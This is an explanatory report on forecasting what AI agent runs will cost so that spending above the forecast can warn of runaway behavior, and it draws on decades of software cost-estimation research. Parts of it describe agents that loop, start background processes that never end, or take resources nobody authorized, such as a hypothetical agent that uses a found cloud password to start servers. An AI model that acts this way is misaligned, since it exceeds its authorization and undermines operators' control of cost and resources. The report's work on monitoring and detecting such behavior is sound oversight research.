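# Forecasting what an AI agent run will cost, as an early warning of runaway behavior

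## What is forecast and what counts as runaway

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database, that it uses to work through a task. One execution of a task is an *agent run*. Model providers charge for the text that the model reads and writes, and the cost of a run is hard to know in advance. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of runs on the same task could differ thirtyfold. Some runs are expensive because something has gone wrong. In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) describes a case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) in which an accounting agent at a financial-services company encountered a corrupted value in a ledger and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000.

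An operator with a good forecast of what each run should cost could treat spending above the forecast as a warning of runaway behavior. A bill is easy to read even when the agent's behavior is hard to interpret. But the warning would be unreliable if the forecast were poor, or if most of the runs that exceeded it were legitimate work that turned out to be hard.

### Why cost outgrows the number of calls

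*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a run proceeds in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. If the model replies with a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message for the user instead of a tool request. The length of the run therefore depends on the model's output, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it stops.

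The text that accumulates along the way is the *context*. Providers measure it in *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes, and the model reads the whole context again at every call. Suppose the context starts at L tokens and grows by g tokens per call. The first call reads L tokens, the next reads L + g, the one after that L + 2g, and over n calls the total is

nL + g·n(n − 1)/2.

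The nL part grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the other part grows roughly with the square of that number. With L = 10,000 and g = 2,000, a run of 30 calls reads 1.17 million tokens and a run of 60 calls reads 4.14 million, so doubling the calls multiplies the tokens read by about 3.5.

Providers reduce this cost by caching the processed form of text the model has already seen and charging less when that text is sent again. *Expensively quadratic*, a post from the software company exe.dev, gives Anthropic's prices for its Opus 4.5 model as $5 per million tokens of fresh input, 1.25 times that to write text into the cache, and a tenth of the base price to read it back. Without caching, the input for the two runs above would cost $5.85 and $20.70. With perfect caching it would cost about $0.98 and $2.81, so doubling the calls still nearly triples the bill. Bolin is right that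 cache hits make the computation grow linearly, but the charge for cache reads still grows with context length times the number of calls. In one ordinary coding conversation that cost $12.93, exe.dev found that cache reads made up half the cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end. *Watch out for cache read costs* calculates a cost of $16.31 for cache reads alone in a 100-turn run on the newer Opus 5, with a context averaging about 330,000 tokens.

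In real runs, g varies from call to call. When Bai and colleagues traced one run, the cost jumped at the calls where the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote long output. Material that enters the context early also costs more, because the model rereads it on each later call. If an agent opens a 20,000-token file at call 5 of 60, the model reads that file 55 times, for 1.1 million tokens in all; if the agent opens it at call 55, the model reads it 5 times, for 100,000 tokens. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting method for agent runs, accounts for this by multiplying the context growth in one stretch of a run by the number of calls in the next. The cost per call can also drop, as it does when Codex replaces a context that has passed a set length with a shorter summary. So a forecaster has to predict both how many calls the agent will make and what will enter the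 context and when, and an error in one prediction magnifies an error in the other.

### What can be metered

Tokens are only one thing to count. An operator could put a meter on any of the following, and each leaves something out.

| Meter | What it registers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | Servers, storage and other services that the agent starts |
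| Money | All charges on the watched account | Charges on other accounts, and charges that post late |
| Calls | Steps in the run | Context size: call 60 counts the same as call 1 |
| Wall time | Stalls and slow tools | Work done in parallel |
| Processor hours | Computation on the operator's own machines | Computation at the model provider |
| Cloud resources | Servers, databases and functions now in existence | Whether anyone needs them |
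| Child agents | Further agents that the first one starts | What each child spends, unless the meter adds it to the parent's total |

How much the choice matters depends on how the operator pays. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) follows one developer through two 28-day periods. In the first, the developer used Anthropic's hosted models, and the logs show 31,901 requests and 15.3 billion input tokens, or about 480,000 tokens per request, with 99.3% of input tokens read from cache. In the second, the model ran on the company's own hardware, and the cost was measured in hardware-hours. A loop on hardware that the company has already paid for adds nothing to a token invoice, but it does increase processor use, which the operator can monitor.

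Some of an agent's work can also happen outside the metered run. Agents often hand searches to child agents, which keep their own context. This moves repeated work out of the main conversation, as exe.dev points out, and a meter attached only to that conversation would miss it. In the 2026 study *Agents of Chaos*, agents with access to email, file systems and the chat service Discord readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no end condition. Such a process can keep using processor time after the agent has stopped, without adding to the token count.

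The meter may also be wrong. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, corrects its own cost ledger, which had counted some cached tokens twice. The ledger overstated spending by a factor of 1.14 in one configuration and by factors of 4.8 to 7.7 in others. An error of that size would hide most of what a forecast could detect. If it affected the live meter but not the data behind the forecast, ordinary runs would look like overruns.

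### Hard tasks, loops and resource acquisition

A run forecast to cost $5 may cost $40 because the task is hard. For example, an agent trying to fix a failing test may discover that the fault runs through a dozen files and work through them, learning something new from each call. Such a run is not runaway, even if the operator dislikes the price or the agent fails to fix the test.

Runaway behavior can also mean a *loop*, in which the agent repeats the same or similar actions without progress. *DeLoop* (2026) gives a stricter definition that a program can check, in which the agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets an identical result. In its example, an agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid. The agent searched for an unvisited server but did not mark the result as visited, so the same search returned the same coordinates three times.

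The strict definition is useful but doesn't quite match what an operator worries about. It counts an agent as looping if it checks a slow build three times and is told each time that the build is still running, even though waiting was the right thing to do. It misses an agent that rewords a useless search forty times. *DeLoop* also counts a run as looping after a single repeat, which may have cost a few cents. Here, a *runaway run* is one that keeps consuming resources without progress, or that takes resources its task did not authorize. Applying the first criterion requires somebody to judge what counts as progress.

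In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) search program code for what they call infinite agentic loops, places where an agent program can go on triggering model calls or tools with no effective limit. Their scanner covered 6,549 code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. In one of them, the program called the model again for as long as its replies contained a web search request, and added each exchange to the context, with no maximum number of calls and no timeout. Hou and colleagues stress that repetition is normal in agents and that the fault is the missing bound. Finding such a fault does not show that a particular run is runaway, because many runs through the faulty code will end normally, and a run can also take hundreds of pointless turns in a program with a sound limit of 500.

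The remaining possibility is *resource acquisition*, in which the agent obtains computing power, accounts, money or further agents beyond what it was given. For example, an agent told to speed up a slow calculation might find a cloud password in a configuration file and use it to start twenty servers. This might take three calls and a few cents' worth of tokens, and the calculation might well finish sooner. The run is runaway because nobody authorized the servers, but usage meters don't record authorization. If the operator had given permission, the same servers and the same bill would be unremarkable. If the password belonged to another organization, the servers would not appear on the operator's bill.

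So the bill alone is not enough to tell the three cases apart, and hard work is difficult to distinguish from a loop even with the full log. Bai and colleagues compared four runs by the same agent on each problem and found that the more expensive runs repeated views and edits of the same files much more often. They describe this repetition as potentially redundant, but add that it does not dominate every expensive run. Rereading a file several times can also be a useful part of debugging.

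### Forecasts, intervals and alarms

A *forecast* here is a prediction of a run's total cost, made before the run starts or partway through. Ouyang and colleagues call the amount spent so far confirmed consumption and the rest remaining consumption. A mid-run forecast adds an estimate of remaining consumption to confirmed consumption.

An alarm needs a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the actual cost with a stated probability, because ordinary runs will often cost somewhat more than a single-number forecast. For a 90% interval, Ouyang and colleagues estimate the cost that 5% of runs should stay under and the cost that 5% should exceed, then widen the range according to how far earlier intervals missed the actual cost.

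In an invented example, an operator starts 200 similar runs, and the forecast gives each a 90% probability of costing between $1 and $6. Of these runs, 180 cost an amount within that range, ten cost less and ten cost more. The *coverage*, the share of actual costs that fall inside their forecast intervals, is 90%. That matches the stated probability, so the forecasts are *calibrated*.

Each of those last ten sets off an *overrun alarm*, an alert that a run has passed the upper end of its interval. The operator reads the logs and finds that three were runaway and seven were hard tasks. The alarms on the seven hard tasks are *false alarms*, which here means any alarm on a run that is not runaway, however expensive, though the operator may still have wanted to know about them. The alarm's *precision*, the share of alarms that come from runaway runs, is three in ten. A fourth runaway run looped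 for a while and stopped at $4 without setting off an alarm. The *base rate*, the share of all runs that are runaway, is therefore four in 200, or 2%.

Coverage alone does not determine the number of alarms. If no run had cost less than $1 and twenty had cost more than $6, coverage would still have been 90%, but there would have been twice as many alarms. Only the upper end matters for a warning system, and it is the harder end to estimate because costs can have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large values occur far more often than under a normal, bell-shaped curve. The threshold then depends on a few extreme runs, since only ten runs in a record of 200 lie in the top 5%.

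When an agent loops, its spending rises, and a forecast that updates during the run tends to rise with it. In *TokenCast*, neither end of the forecast interval can fall below what the run has already spent, so spending can never exceed the latest upper bound. An alarm therefore has to keep an earlier bound and fire when either the spending or the revised forecast exceeds it.

### Alarms and budget caps

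An alarm prompts a person to check the run, while a *budget cap* stops the run when spending reaches a set amount. Both can use the same threshold, but a mistake does more harm with a cap. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of somebody's attention, but a cap that cuts off a hard task may lose all the agent's work so far.

Google Cloud recommends using both, investigating unusual daily costs and capping the services whose costs vary most. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes caps that do not stop all spending immediately. The customer gets emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, and at 100% the service pauses. Requests already under way run to completion, and existing servers and storage keep running and incurring charges. Enforcement takes some time, and the customer pays for the overshoot. Each cap applies to one service in one project for a calendar month, so it cannot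 distinguish a single bad run from a busy week. If somebody lifts the cap by hand, it will not trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount, so lifting it after a mistaken stop can leave the project unprotected for weeks.

Speed matters for alarms as well. Google Cloud bases most of its caps on quick estimates at list price because actual charges can take more than 24 hours to appear in billing reports. An alarm based on those reports would have reached the accounting agent's owner long after the hour in which the agent spent $50,000.

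Two questions need evidence. The first is whether cost forecasts are calibrated in the upper tail, so that a bound meant to be passed by one run in twenty is passed about that often. The second is whether passing the bound indicates runaway behavior or only a harder task than the forecaster expected. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the other. The invented operator had calibrated forecasts, but seven out of ten alarms were false. Records of human software projects can help with calibration, but they contain no runaway agents, so evidence on the second question has to come from agent runs that somebody has inspected and labeled.

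## How far software cost estimates miss in project records

Software companies were comparing estimated with actual costs decades before anyone ran an AI agent. Each of their records covers a project that takes months or years, and the cost is mostly people's working time, counted in person-months.

### A formula fitted to finished projects

In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), the American engineer Barry Boehm published the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which predicts the effort a program will take from its length. Its basic equation is

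effort = a × size^b,

with effort in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. Boehm gave three pairs of values for a and b. For "organic" projects, in which a small team does familiar work, they are 2.4 and 1.05. For "embedded" projects, in which the software has to fit tight hardware and operating constraints, they are 3.6 and 1.20. An intermediate class has 3.0 and 1.12.

For a program of 32,000 lines, the equation gives 2.4 × 32^1.05, or about 91 person-months, if the project is organic, and 3.6 × 32^1.20, or about 230, if it is embedded. A manager who picks the wrong class can therefore be off by a factor of 2.5 even with an exact line count. Because b is greater than 1, effort grows slightly faster than size. Doubling the program multiplies the effort by 2.1 in the organic class and 2.3 in the embedded class. An agent's token use can grow much more steeply with the number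 of calls.

Boehm set these values to match finished projects, so a good match with those projects doesn't show how well the equation would predict a project from another company. When Boehm and others revised the model in the 1990s, they wrote in *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* that the original had worked reasonably well for custom software built to a specification, but had run into increasing difficulty with business software.

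One of the studies they cited for that was a test of COCOMO and three rival models, SLIM, Function Points and ESTIMACS. Kemerer (1986), in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, summarized the test, which appeared in full in 1987. Kemerer collected data on 15 completed projects from a national consulting firm, most of them written in the business language COBOL and averaging about 200,000 lines. He ran each model on each project and calculated the *magnitude of relative error*, or MRE:

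MRE = |actual − estimate| / actual.

The models' average errors ranged from 85% to 772%, and many were between 500% and 600%. An estimate can't be lower than zero, so an underestimate can't have an error above 100%. Averages of 500% must therefore come from estimates that were several times too high. An overrun alarm based on such estimates would have missed all but very large overruns.

Kemerer then recalibrated each model by fitting a straight line from its estimates to the actual effort. After recalibration, the best model, SLIM, accounted for 88% of the variation in effort. The uncalibrated estimates had been a fairly good guide to which projects would be large, but their scale was wrong for this firm. For example, a model that always gives six times the right answer has an error of 500%, and dividing its output by six removes the error.

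The 88% is still optimistic, because it comes from the same 15 projects that Kemerer used to fit the line, so it too measures fit rather than prediction. SLIM and COCOMO also need a line count, which Kemerer took from finished programs. He pointed out that a count estimated before a project starts would probably be much less accurate. Operators of AI agents have the same problem with any forecast that depends on the number of calls, which nobody knows until the run is over. A forecast fitted to one company's agents and tasks could also be wrong by a large constant factor at another company until that company collects its own records.

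### An error measure that favors low estimates

Researchers usually summarize the accuracy of a set of estimates with the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE) or with PRED(25), the share of estimates within 25% of the actual cost. The MMRE has a flaw that matters when choosing a forecast for an alarm.

Relative error, the size of the miss divided by the actual cost, has no upper limit for overestimates but cannot exceed 100% for underestimates. *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation* (Shepperd and MacDonell, 2012) illustrates this with two projects, one estimated at 100 that actually cost 10 and another estimated at 10 that cost 100. Both estimates miss by 90 units, but the relative error is 900% for the first and 90% for the second.

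An operator who picked a forecasting method by MMRE would tend to get one that runs low, and would then receive alarms about ordinary runs. Suppose a kind of task costs $2, $4 or $12 with equal probability, for an average of $6. Always forecasting $6 gives relative errors of 200%, 50% and 50%, which average to an MMRE of 100%. Always forecasting the median, $4, gives an MMRE of 56%. Always forecasting $2 gives 44%, the best of the three, even though two tasks out of three will cost more. Always forecasting zero gives 100%, the same as forecasting the true average.

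*A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* makes a weaker claim in its published version than in its 2002 working paper. In the working paper, the researchers wrote that MMRE does not select the best model and that 15 to 25 years of results might be unreliable. In the published article, Foss, Stensrud and colleagues (2003) wrote that MMRE does not *always* select the best model, and that this casts some doubt on earlier comparisons. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because an MMRE ranking can be right by luck or because one model is better on every measure.

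Shepperd and MacDonell re-examined an earlier study, co-written by Shepperd, of two ways to estimate telecommunications projects. Analogy with similar past projects had an MMRE of 39% and statistical regression had an MMRE of 86%, so the original study preferred analogy. But the average absolute error was 136 units of effort for analogy and 125 for regression, a difference small enough to be chance. Analogy had badly underestimated one large project, predicting 123 units when the actual figure was 992, and this entered the MMRE as an error of less than 90%.

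Shepperd and MacDonell also compared estimates with random guessing, which predicts a project's cost by using the actual cost of another project drawn from the same data. On one dataset, two published methods did worse than a typical random guess. On another, with 77 projects, the best method cut the average miss by 68% compared with guessing. They call even that a medium-sized improvement, because the size of the misses varied so much from project to project. Their baseline would be easy to apply to agents. If a forecast is no more accurate than the cost of another run picked at random, it provides no useful information about the task's cost.

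### How often projects overrun, and by how much

The usual figures for overruns come from surveys of managers. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) covers ten of them and concludes that 60–80% of projects exceed their budget or schedule, by an average of 30–40%. For *A survey on software estimation in the Norwegian industry*, Moløkken-Østvold, Jørgensen and others later interviewed managers of 52 projects and found an average effort overrun of 41%. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (IEEE Software, republished by InfoQ) puts the average overrun at about 30%, with little sign of improvement since the 1980s.

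These numbers are less reliable than their agreement suggests. None of the ten surveys used a random sample. The response rates that Moløkken and Jørgensen could find ranged from 22.5% to 51.4%. Most of the surveys relied on questionnaires sent to managers, who may prefer not to report large overruns in their own projects.

The 34% overrun often cited as the "average" from a 1984 study by Jenkins, Naumann and Wetherbe, which covered 72 projects in 23 American organizations, is listed as a median in Moløkken and Jørgensen's review. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) reports that the mean in the same study was 66.7% and that the worst project went over by 525%. So even in a fairly small sample, a few bad projects had pulled the mean to about twice the median.

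Some companies estimate much more accurately. *An empirical study of maintenance and development estimation accuracy* (Kitchenham, Lawrence Pfleeger and colleagues, 2002) analyzed 145 projects managed by one outsourcing company. Its staff made at least two estimates for each project and chose one as the basis for the client's budget. Of the chosen estimates, 63% fell within 25% of the actual effort, and the average error was 26%. They were significantly more accurate than a regression on function points, a measure of how much a program does, even though the regression used the company's own data. The company was estimating the kind of work it did all the time, which is probably the most favorable situation for an estimator, but more than a third of its estimates still missed by over 25%.

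That comparison favors human judgment over formulas, but the wider evidence is evenly split. Shepperd and MacDonell cite a review of 15 studies in which experts did better in five, models did better in five, and five found no difference.

### The dispute over the CHAOS figures

The best-known figure, an average cost overrun of 189%, is far higher than any of these. The Standish Group, an American consultancy, reported it in 1994, and other writers repeated it for years, some of them in government reports.

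In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken tried to find out what Standish's 189% figure for cost overruns meant. Standish described it in one place as the average overrun of "challenged" projects, roughly those that finished late, over budget or with features missing, and in another as the average for challenged and cancelled projects together. In a third description, projects cost 189% of their original estimates, which would be an overrun of only 89%. Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's own breakdown of overruns by size and got a figure close to 89%.

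Even 89% is well above the figures in the other surveys, and the way Standish collected its data may explain why. Its questionnaire seems to have had no place to record a project that came in under budget, and Standish wrote that it had asked executives to share "failure stories". When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it had selected projects, Standish replied that answering would be like giving its business away. A column in Communications of the ACM describes similar rebuffs to other researchers. In Standish's later surveys the average fell to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998 and 43% in 2002. The drop between 1996 and 1998 seems more likely to reflect a change in which projects Standish heard about than a halving of the industry's overruns.

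Jørgensen and Moløkken don't claim to have proved the 1994 figure wrong, since they would need Standish's data to do that. But there is no good reason to use it as a benchmark, and doing so has caused some trouble. They describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate. A report on the project's performance excused the overrun because it was below the supposed industry average of 189%.

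In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) applied Standish's definitions to their own data, 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 projects. The resulting figures did not reflect what had happened in the organizations they studied. One of their objections is that Standish's measure of accuracy always counts finishing below the estimate as success, so a manager can succeed every time by inflating the estimate. An overrun alarm can be defeated in the same way. An operator who forecasts that every $5 run will cost less than $1,000 will almost never be wrong or get a warning.

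They also object to averaging forecasts that different organizations made in different ways, with unknown biases. Many records besides Standish's have this problem. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, argue that imprecise use of terms makes records of estimation accuracy hard to interpret. Depending on the company, a 30% overrun may be measured against the cost it thought most likely, the budget it agreed with a client, or a bid it made low enough to win the contract.

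### The tail

If the typical error were 30% and large overruns were rare enough, an alarm set at twice the estimate would leave plenty of room.

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) covers 1,471 information technology projects with an average cost of $167 million, 92% of them run by public agencies. The average overrun was 27%, in line with the surveys, but one project in six went over budget by an average of 200%. If these are simple averages over projects, that sixth alone adds about 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five-sixths must have finished about 8% under budget on average. There may be no group of projects in the sample whose overrun was close to 27%.

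The 2022 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues is larger and gives more detail on extreme overruns. They obtained records from companies and, through freedom of information requests, from American government agencies. They could compare actual with estimated cost for 4,677 projects. The median ratio was 1.0, with overruns about as common as underruns, but the mean was 1.8. At the extreme, a small job to customize workflow software had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much.

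Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the ratios above 2 fit a *power law*, a curve on which large values become rarer at a steady rate however far out one looks. Its density is proportional to x^−α, where x is the ratio of actual to estimated cost and α sets how fast the tail thins out. Their best value for α was 2.3. It follows that, among the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost more than x times the estimate is

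(x/2)^−1.3.

This gives 41% for a ratio of 4. Of the projects that reach 4, 41% reach 8, and of those, 41% reach 16. A project that has already cost eight times its estimate is therefore as likely to double again as one that has just passed twice its estimate. On a normal curve, each further doubling would be far less likely than the one before.

The paper puts 495 projects, or 26.5%, in this tail, but 495 out of 4,677 is 10.6%. The lower percentage also fits the other results better. A power law with these values has a mean of about 8.7, so a tail with 10.6% of the projects would add 0.92 to the overall mean. The remaining projects would then need an average ratio of 0.99 to bring the overall mean to 1.8, which is plausible when the median is 1.0. A tail with 26.5% of the projects would add 2.3, which is more than the overall mean.

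Based on the 10.6% figure, an alarm set at twice the estimate would have gone off for about one project in ten. Because overruns have a heavy tail, the threshold would have to be about 3.6 times the estimate for the alarm to go off for only one project in twenty, and about 12 times for one in a hundred.

Extreme overruns also make the average overrun a poor guide. If the $1,500 project is grouped with 99 projects that finished exactly on budget, the average overrun is 279%, and without that project it is zero. Most samples of this size will contain nothing so extreme and will give a reassuring average, while the occasional sample that does will give an alarming one. Collecting more data helps less than usual because larger samples also bring larger extremes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues calculate that the expected largest overrun grows with the number of projects raised to the power 0.77, so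 it is about six times as large with ten times as many projects.

They also write that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist. The mathematics is standard. A power law has infinite variance when α is below 3, and its mean is infinite too when α is below 2. But α fell below 2 only when they started the tail at ratios between 7.1 and 18.8, which probably leaves about a hundred projects or fewer. Real overruns are also limited, because at some point the money runs out or somebody cancels the project. A safer conclusion is that an average from a few dozen or a few hundred projects is unstable.

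The evidence for a power law specifically is good but not decisive. Two goodness-of-fit tests found no significant departure from a power law, and a lognormal curve, the usual alternative, did worse in a direct comparison. Small, medium and large projects all had similar tails, so the result does not come only from tiny projects with careless budgets. However, the estimated starting point of the tail was uncertain, and when the researchers resampled their data, the number of projects in the tail averaged 791 with a standard deviation of 485. The choice between these curves matters most far out in the tail, and much less for a threshold that one project in twenty should exceed.

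Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that the power-law tail arises because trouble in one part of a system spreads to the parts that depend on it. They simulated 5,000 projects, each with 300 components. Most components had few or no dependents, but one had 25 and another had 75. In each project, one random component went over budget by up to 280 times its normal cost, and the same overrun spread to every component connected to it, directly or through others. The simulated projects also had a power-law tail. This shows that the mechanism could produce such a tail, but the simulation assumes very large overruns from the start and lets them spread without shrinking. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on real projects. An agent that fixes one file and breaks three others may have a similar problem, but the resemblance is not evidence of how heavy the tail of agent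 costs is.

### What project records leave out

Most of these records contain one estimate and one actual cost for each project, so they can't show how often a stated 90% range contains the actual cost or whether early overspending predicts the final cost. The first question requires experiments with human estimators, and the second requires records from projects in progress. Some of the records' other limits matter less for agents.

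The estimate can affect the cost. A team that knows its budget may cut features or skip testing to stay within it, which makes the estimate look more accurate than it was. Kitchenham and colleagues found little evidence that managers had worked toward the chosen estimates, but they studied only one company. Pressure can also change the estimate itself. Moløkken and Jørgensen describe estimators who began with a realistic figure and lowered it because management found it unacceptable. An agent that never sees its forecast can't work toward it, but the forecast can affect the cost if the operator puts the budget in the agent's instructions or lets the agent check how much it has spent.

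Costs can also miss the estimate because the work changes. In one of the surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed, 51% of respondents blamed cost overruns on optimistic estimates and 50% blamed changes in design or implementation. In another, the highest-rated cause of inaccurate estimates was frequent requests for changes by users. If a project doubles in cost because the client asked for twice as much, the original estimate may have been excellent. Estimates for agent runs are easier to judge when the task is a fixed piece of text that nobody edits after the start. In an interactive session, a user who adds three requests along the way changes the scope as a client would, so the log needs to separate those requests from the original task.

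Cancelled projects are a more serious gap. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left them out because organizations often don't record their final cost, and note that including them would probably make the results worse. Of the 367 firms they approached, 29 provided data, and firms that track and share their costs may manage projects better than most. Unlike many cancelled projects, a stopped agent run leaves a record of its cost, but only up to the point where it was stopped. A run stopped at $20 might have finished at $21 or gone on to $2,000. If the operator drops such runs from the history, it will be missing hard tasks that hit a budget cap, and the next forecast will be too low for similar tasks. Keeping the runs but treating $20 as the full cost also makes the forecast too low, though by less.

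A company almost never builds the same system twice, so when a project costs double its estimate, nobody can tell whether the estimator misjudged the work or whether the same team, starting again, would have finished on budget. An operator can easily check this with an agent by running the same task many times from the same starting point. If repeat runs differ by as much as the thirtyfold Bai and colleagues found, even a perfect forecaster who saw only the task description would have to give a very wide range.

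## How often 90% ranges hold in experiments with human estimators

Researchers test how well people judge their own uncertainty by asking them for a minimum and a maximum effort, with a stated probability, usually 90%, that the actual effort will fall between the two. They then count how many of the ranges contain the actual effort, either once the work is finished or, for work completed beforehand, once the effort is revealed. Studies of human estimators call coverage the *hit rate*.

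*Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (Connolly and Dean, 1997) is an early software study of this kind. Magne Jørgensen and colleagues at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway wrote many of the later ones, including *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2003), *Better Sure than Safe?* (Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, 2004) and *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* (Jørgensen, 2004).

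| Source | Who gave the ranges | Work estimated | Confidence requested | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connolly and Dean | Advanced programming students | Their own tasks, each under a week | 98% | About 60% |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | Staff of three company projects | 49 activities | No number; a miss should be "very unlikely" | 21%, 33% and 44% |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | Members of 13 student projects | About 195 activities | 90% | 62% |
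| Jørgensen and colleagues | 20 professionals | One finished project | 90% | 10% |
| Jørgensen and Sjøberg | 13 professionals | Five finished tasks from another company | 90% | 68% |
| Jørgensen | Professionals in an experiment | 30 finished tasks | 90% | 64%, 70% and 81% on successive groups of ten |
| Jørgensen | Staff of two companies | 47 of their own projects | 90% | 74% |

None of these groups reached the requested confidence level. The students in the top row should have missed once in fifty tries but missed about twenty times. Their 60% hit rate is Jørgensen and colleagues' figure for the study. Connolly and Dean's own summary is slightly worse, with almost half of the outcomes in the outermost 1% tails.

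The professionals did no better than the students, which weakens the objection that the participants were students working on week-long tasks. The staff of the three company projects estimated their total effort to within 6%, 13% and 15%, which is good by industry standards, but fewer than half of their ranges for individual activities contained the actual effort. The student teams had recently learned about overconfidence in a course, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that nobody expected narrow ranges from them.

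Three projects is a small sample. Jørgensen and colleagues examined more than 100 projects in six organizations. About 30% had ranges for their activities, but only three had logged the actual hours in a form that could be compared with the ranges. In the others, nobody could easily have checked how accurate the ranges were.

The 10% figure rests on the outcome of a single project. Twenty professionals read the specification of a project that had taken about 2,400 hours, and only two of their ranges included that number. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have finished the same project in much less time. However, the ranges differed so much that luck can't be the whole explanation. One project manager gave 268 to 332 hours and another gave 1,400 to 2,200. No single outcome would have fallen inside more than 11 of the 20 ranges.

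The evidence also comes from few researchers, and Jørgensen co-wrote every study in the table except Connolly and Dean's. In *Time Predictions* (2018), a book that reviews research on such estimates, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen write that their choice of topics probably favors their own work and that some topics rest on a single study.

### Misses above the range

With a hit rate of 68%, anywhere from none to 32% of jobs could set off an overrun alarm, because only work that exceeds the maximum would trigger it. Jørgensen and Sjøberg printed every range their 13 professionals gave, so misses above and below the range can be counted separately. On the five tasks in the table, 44 of the 65 ranges held. The work took less than the minimum in 13 cases and more than the maximum in eight. The upper limit therefore failed 12% of the time, well below the overall miss rate of 32% but above the 5% expected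 of a calibrated 90% range with its misses split evenly. An operator relying on that limit would have had between two and three times as many alarms as planned.

It also depends heavily on which tasks are in the sample. Six of the eight overruns came from one task. The task just before these five, a change to 25 lines of code in a large application, took 56 hours. Twelve of the 13 professionals had set their upper limit below that, and the median limit was 14 hours.

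For the 2,400-hour project, all 18 misses were upper limits that were too low. Jørgensen and colleagues think this is because people who build an estimate from a list of activities leave some out, so the total comes out low even if the range for each listed activity is fair. The developers, who listed the work in most detail, had no hits, and neither did the project managers. Both hits came from engagement managers, who dealt with customers and contracts. There were only five people in each role, so this is only a hint, but a forecast that adds up the steps in an agent's plan could easily come out low for the same reason.

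### Why people make ranges too narrow

Part of the answer seems to be that estimators pay little attention to the probability. Jørgensen and colleagues gave 105 computer science students the same short programming specification and divided them into four groups, which had to give ranges with 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% confidence. They measured each range's width relative to the estimate:

width = (maximum − minimum) / estimate.

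The median width was 0.8 in the 50% group and 0.7 in each of the others. If effort followed a normal curve and 0.8 were right for 50%, the 90% ranges should have had a width of about 2.0 and the 99% ranges about 3.1. Nobody wrote the program, so the experiment can't show which confidence level was right for the ranges students gave. Each student saw only one level, and Jørgensen and colleagues expect that most people would widen the range if asked for both 50% and 99%. Still, an operator who gets too many alarms from somebody's 90% limits may not get fewer by asking for 99% limits instead.

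Concern for reputation can also lead developers to give narrow ranges. One developer told the researchers that a very wide range would look like a total lack of competence, and that they would rather miss more often. To test whether managers think this way, Jørgensen and colleagues showed 37 software professionals the records of two invented developers who had estimated the same five tasks with 90% confidence. One gave narrow ranges, three of which held, and the other gave wide ranges, four of which held. As project managers, 35 of the 37 would prefer the narrow ranges, even though the table they were shown included the actual effort.

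In another comparison, two developers gave identical ranges, and three of the five ranges contained the actual value. One developer had claimed 90% confidence and the other 60%, which was exactly right. Only 14 people preferred the 60% developer, while 15 preferred the overconfident one, and 11 of those 15 said the developer they had rejected knew more about the uncertainty. An estimator can therefore give too narrow a range because that is what the manager wants.

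People may judge wide ranges more kindly in other settings. *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) reports four experiments on forecasts of floods and volcanic eruptions. People rated a forecast as accurate if the outcome fell anywhere inside the range or on its edge, with little regard to how close it was to the most likely value. Judging forecasts this way would favor wide ranges after the event, which seems to conflict with the responses of the 35 managers. The difference may be that the managers treated a range as evidence of how well the estimator could program, which people don't do with a flood forecast.

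*Anchoring* is another possible cause. An estimator who has just written down 100 hours starts from that number and adjusts too little in either direction. Jørgensen and Sjøberg list this among their explanations but did not test it. The professionals they studied found it very hard to describe how they had chosen their limits, so interviews are unlikely to show whether anchoring is the cause.

Software estimators also lack feedback. According to studies that Jørgensen and colleagues cite, weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people who bet on horse races avoid overconfidence. All of them make many similar predictions and soon learn the results. A software estimator may wait months for a result, and can then blame a miss on a change in the project's scope. An operator of AI agents is more like a weather forecaster, because they learn what a run cost within minutes or hours and may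 start the next similar run the same day.

### Asking a different question

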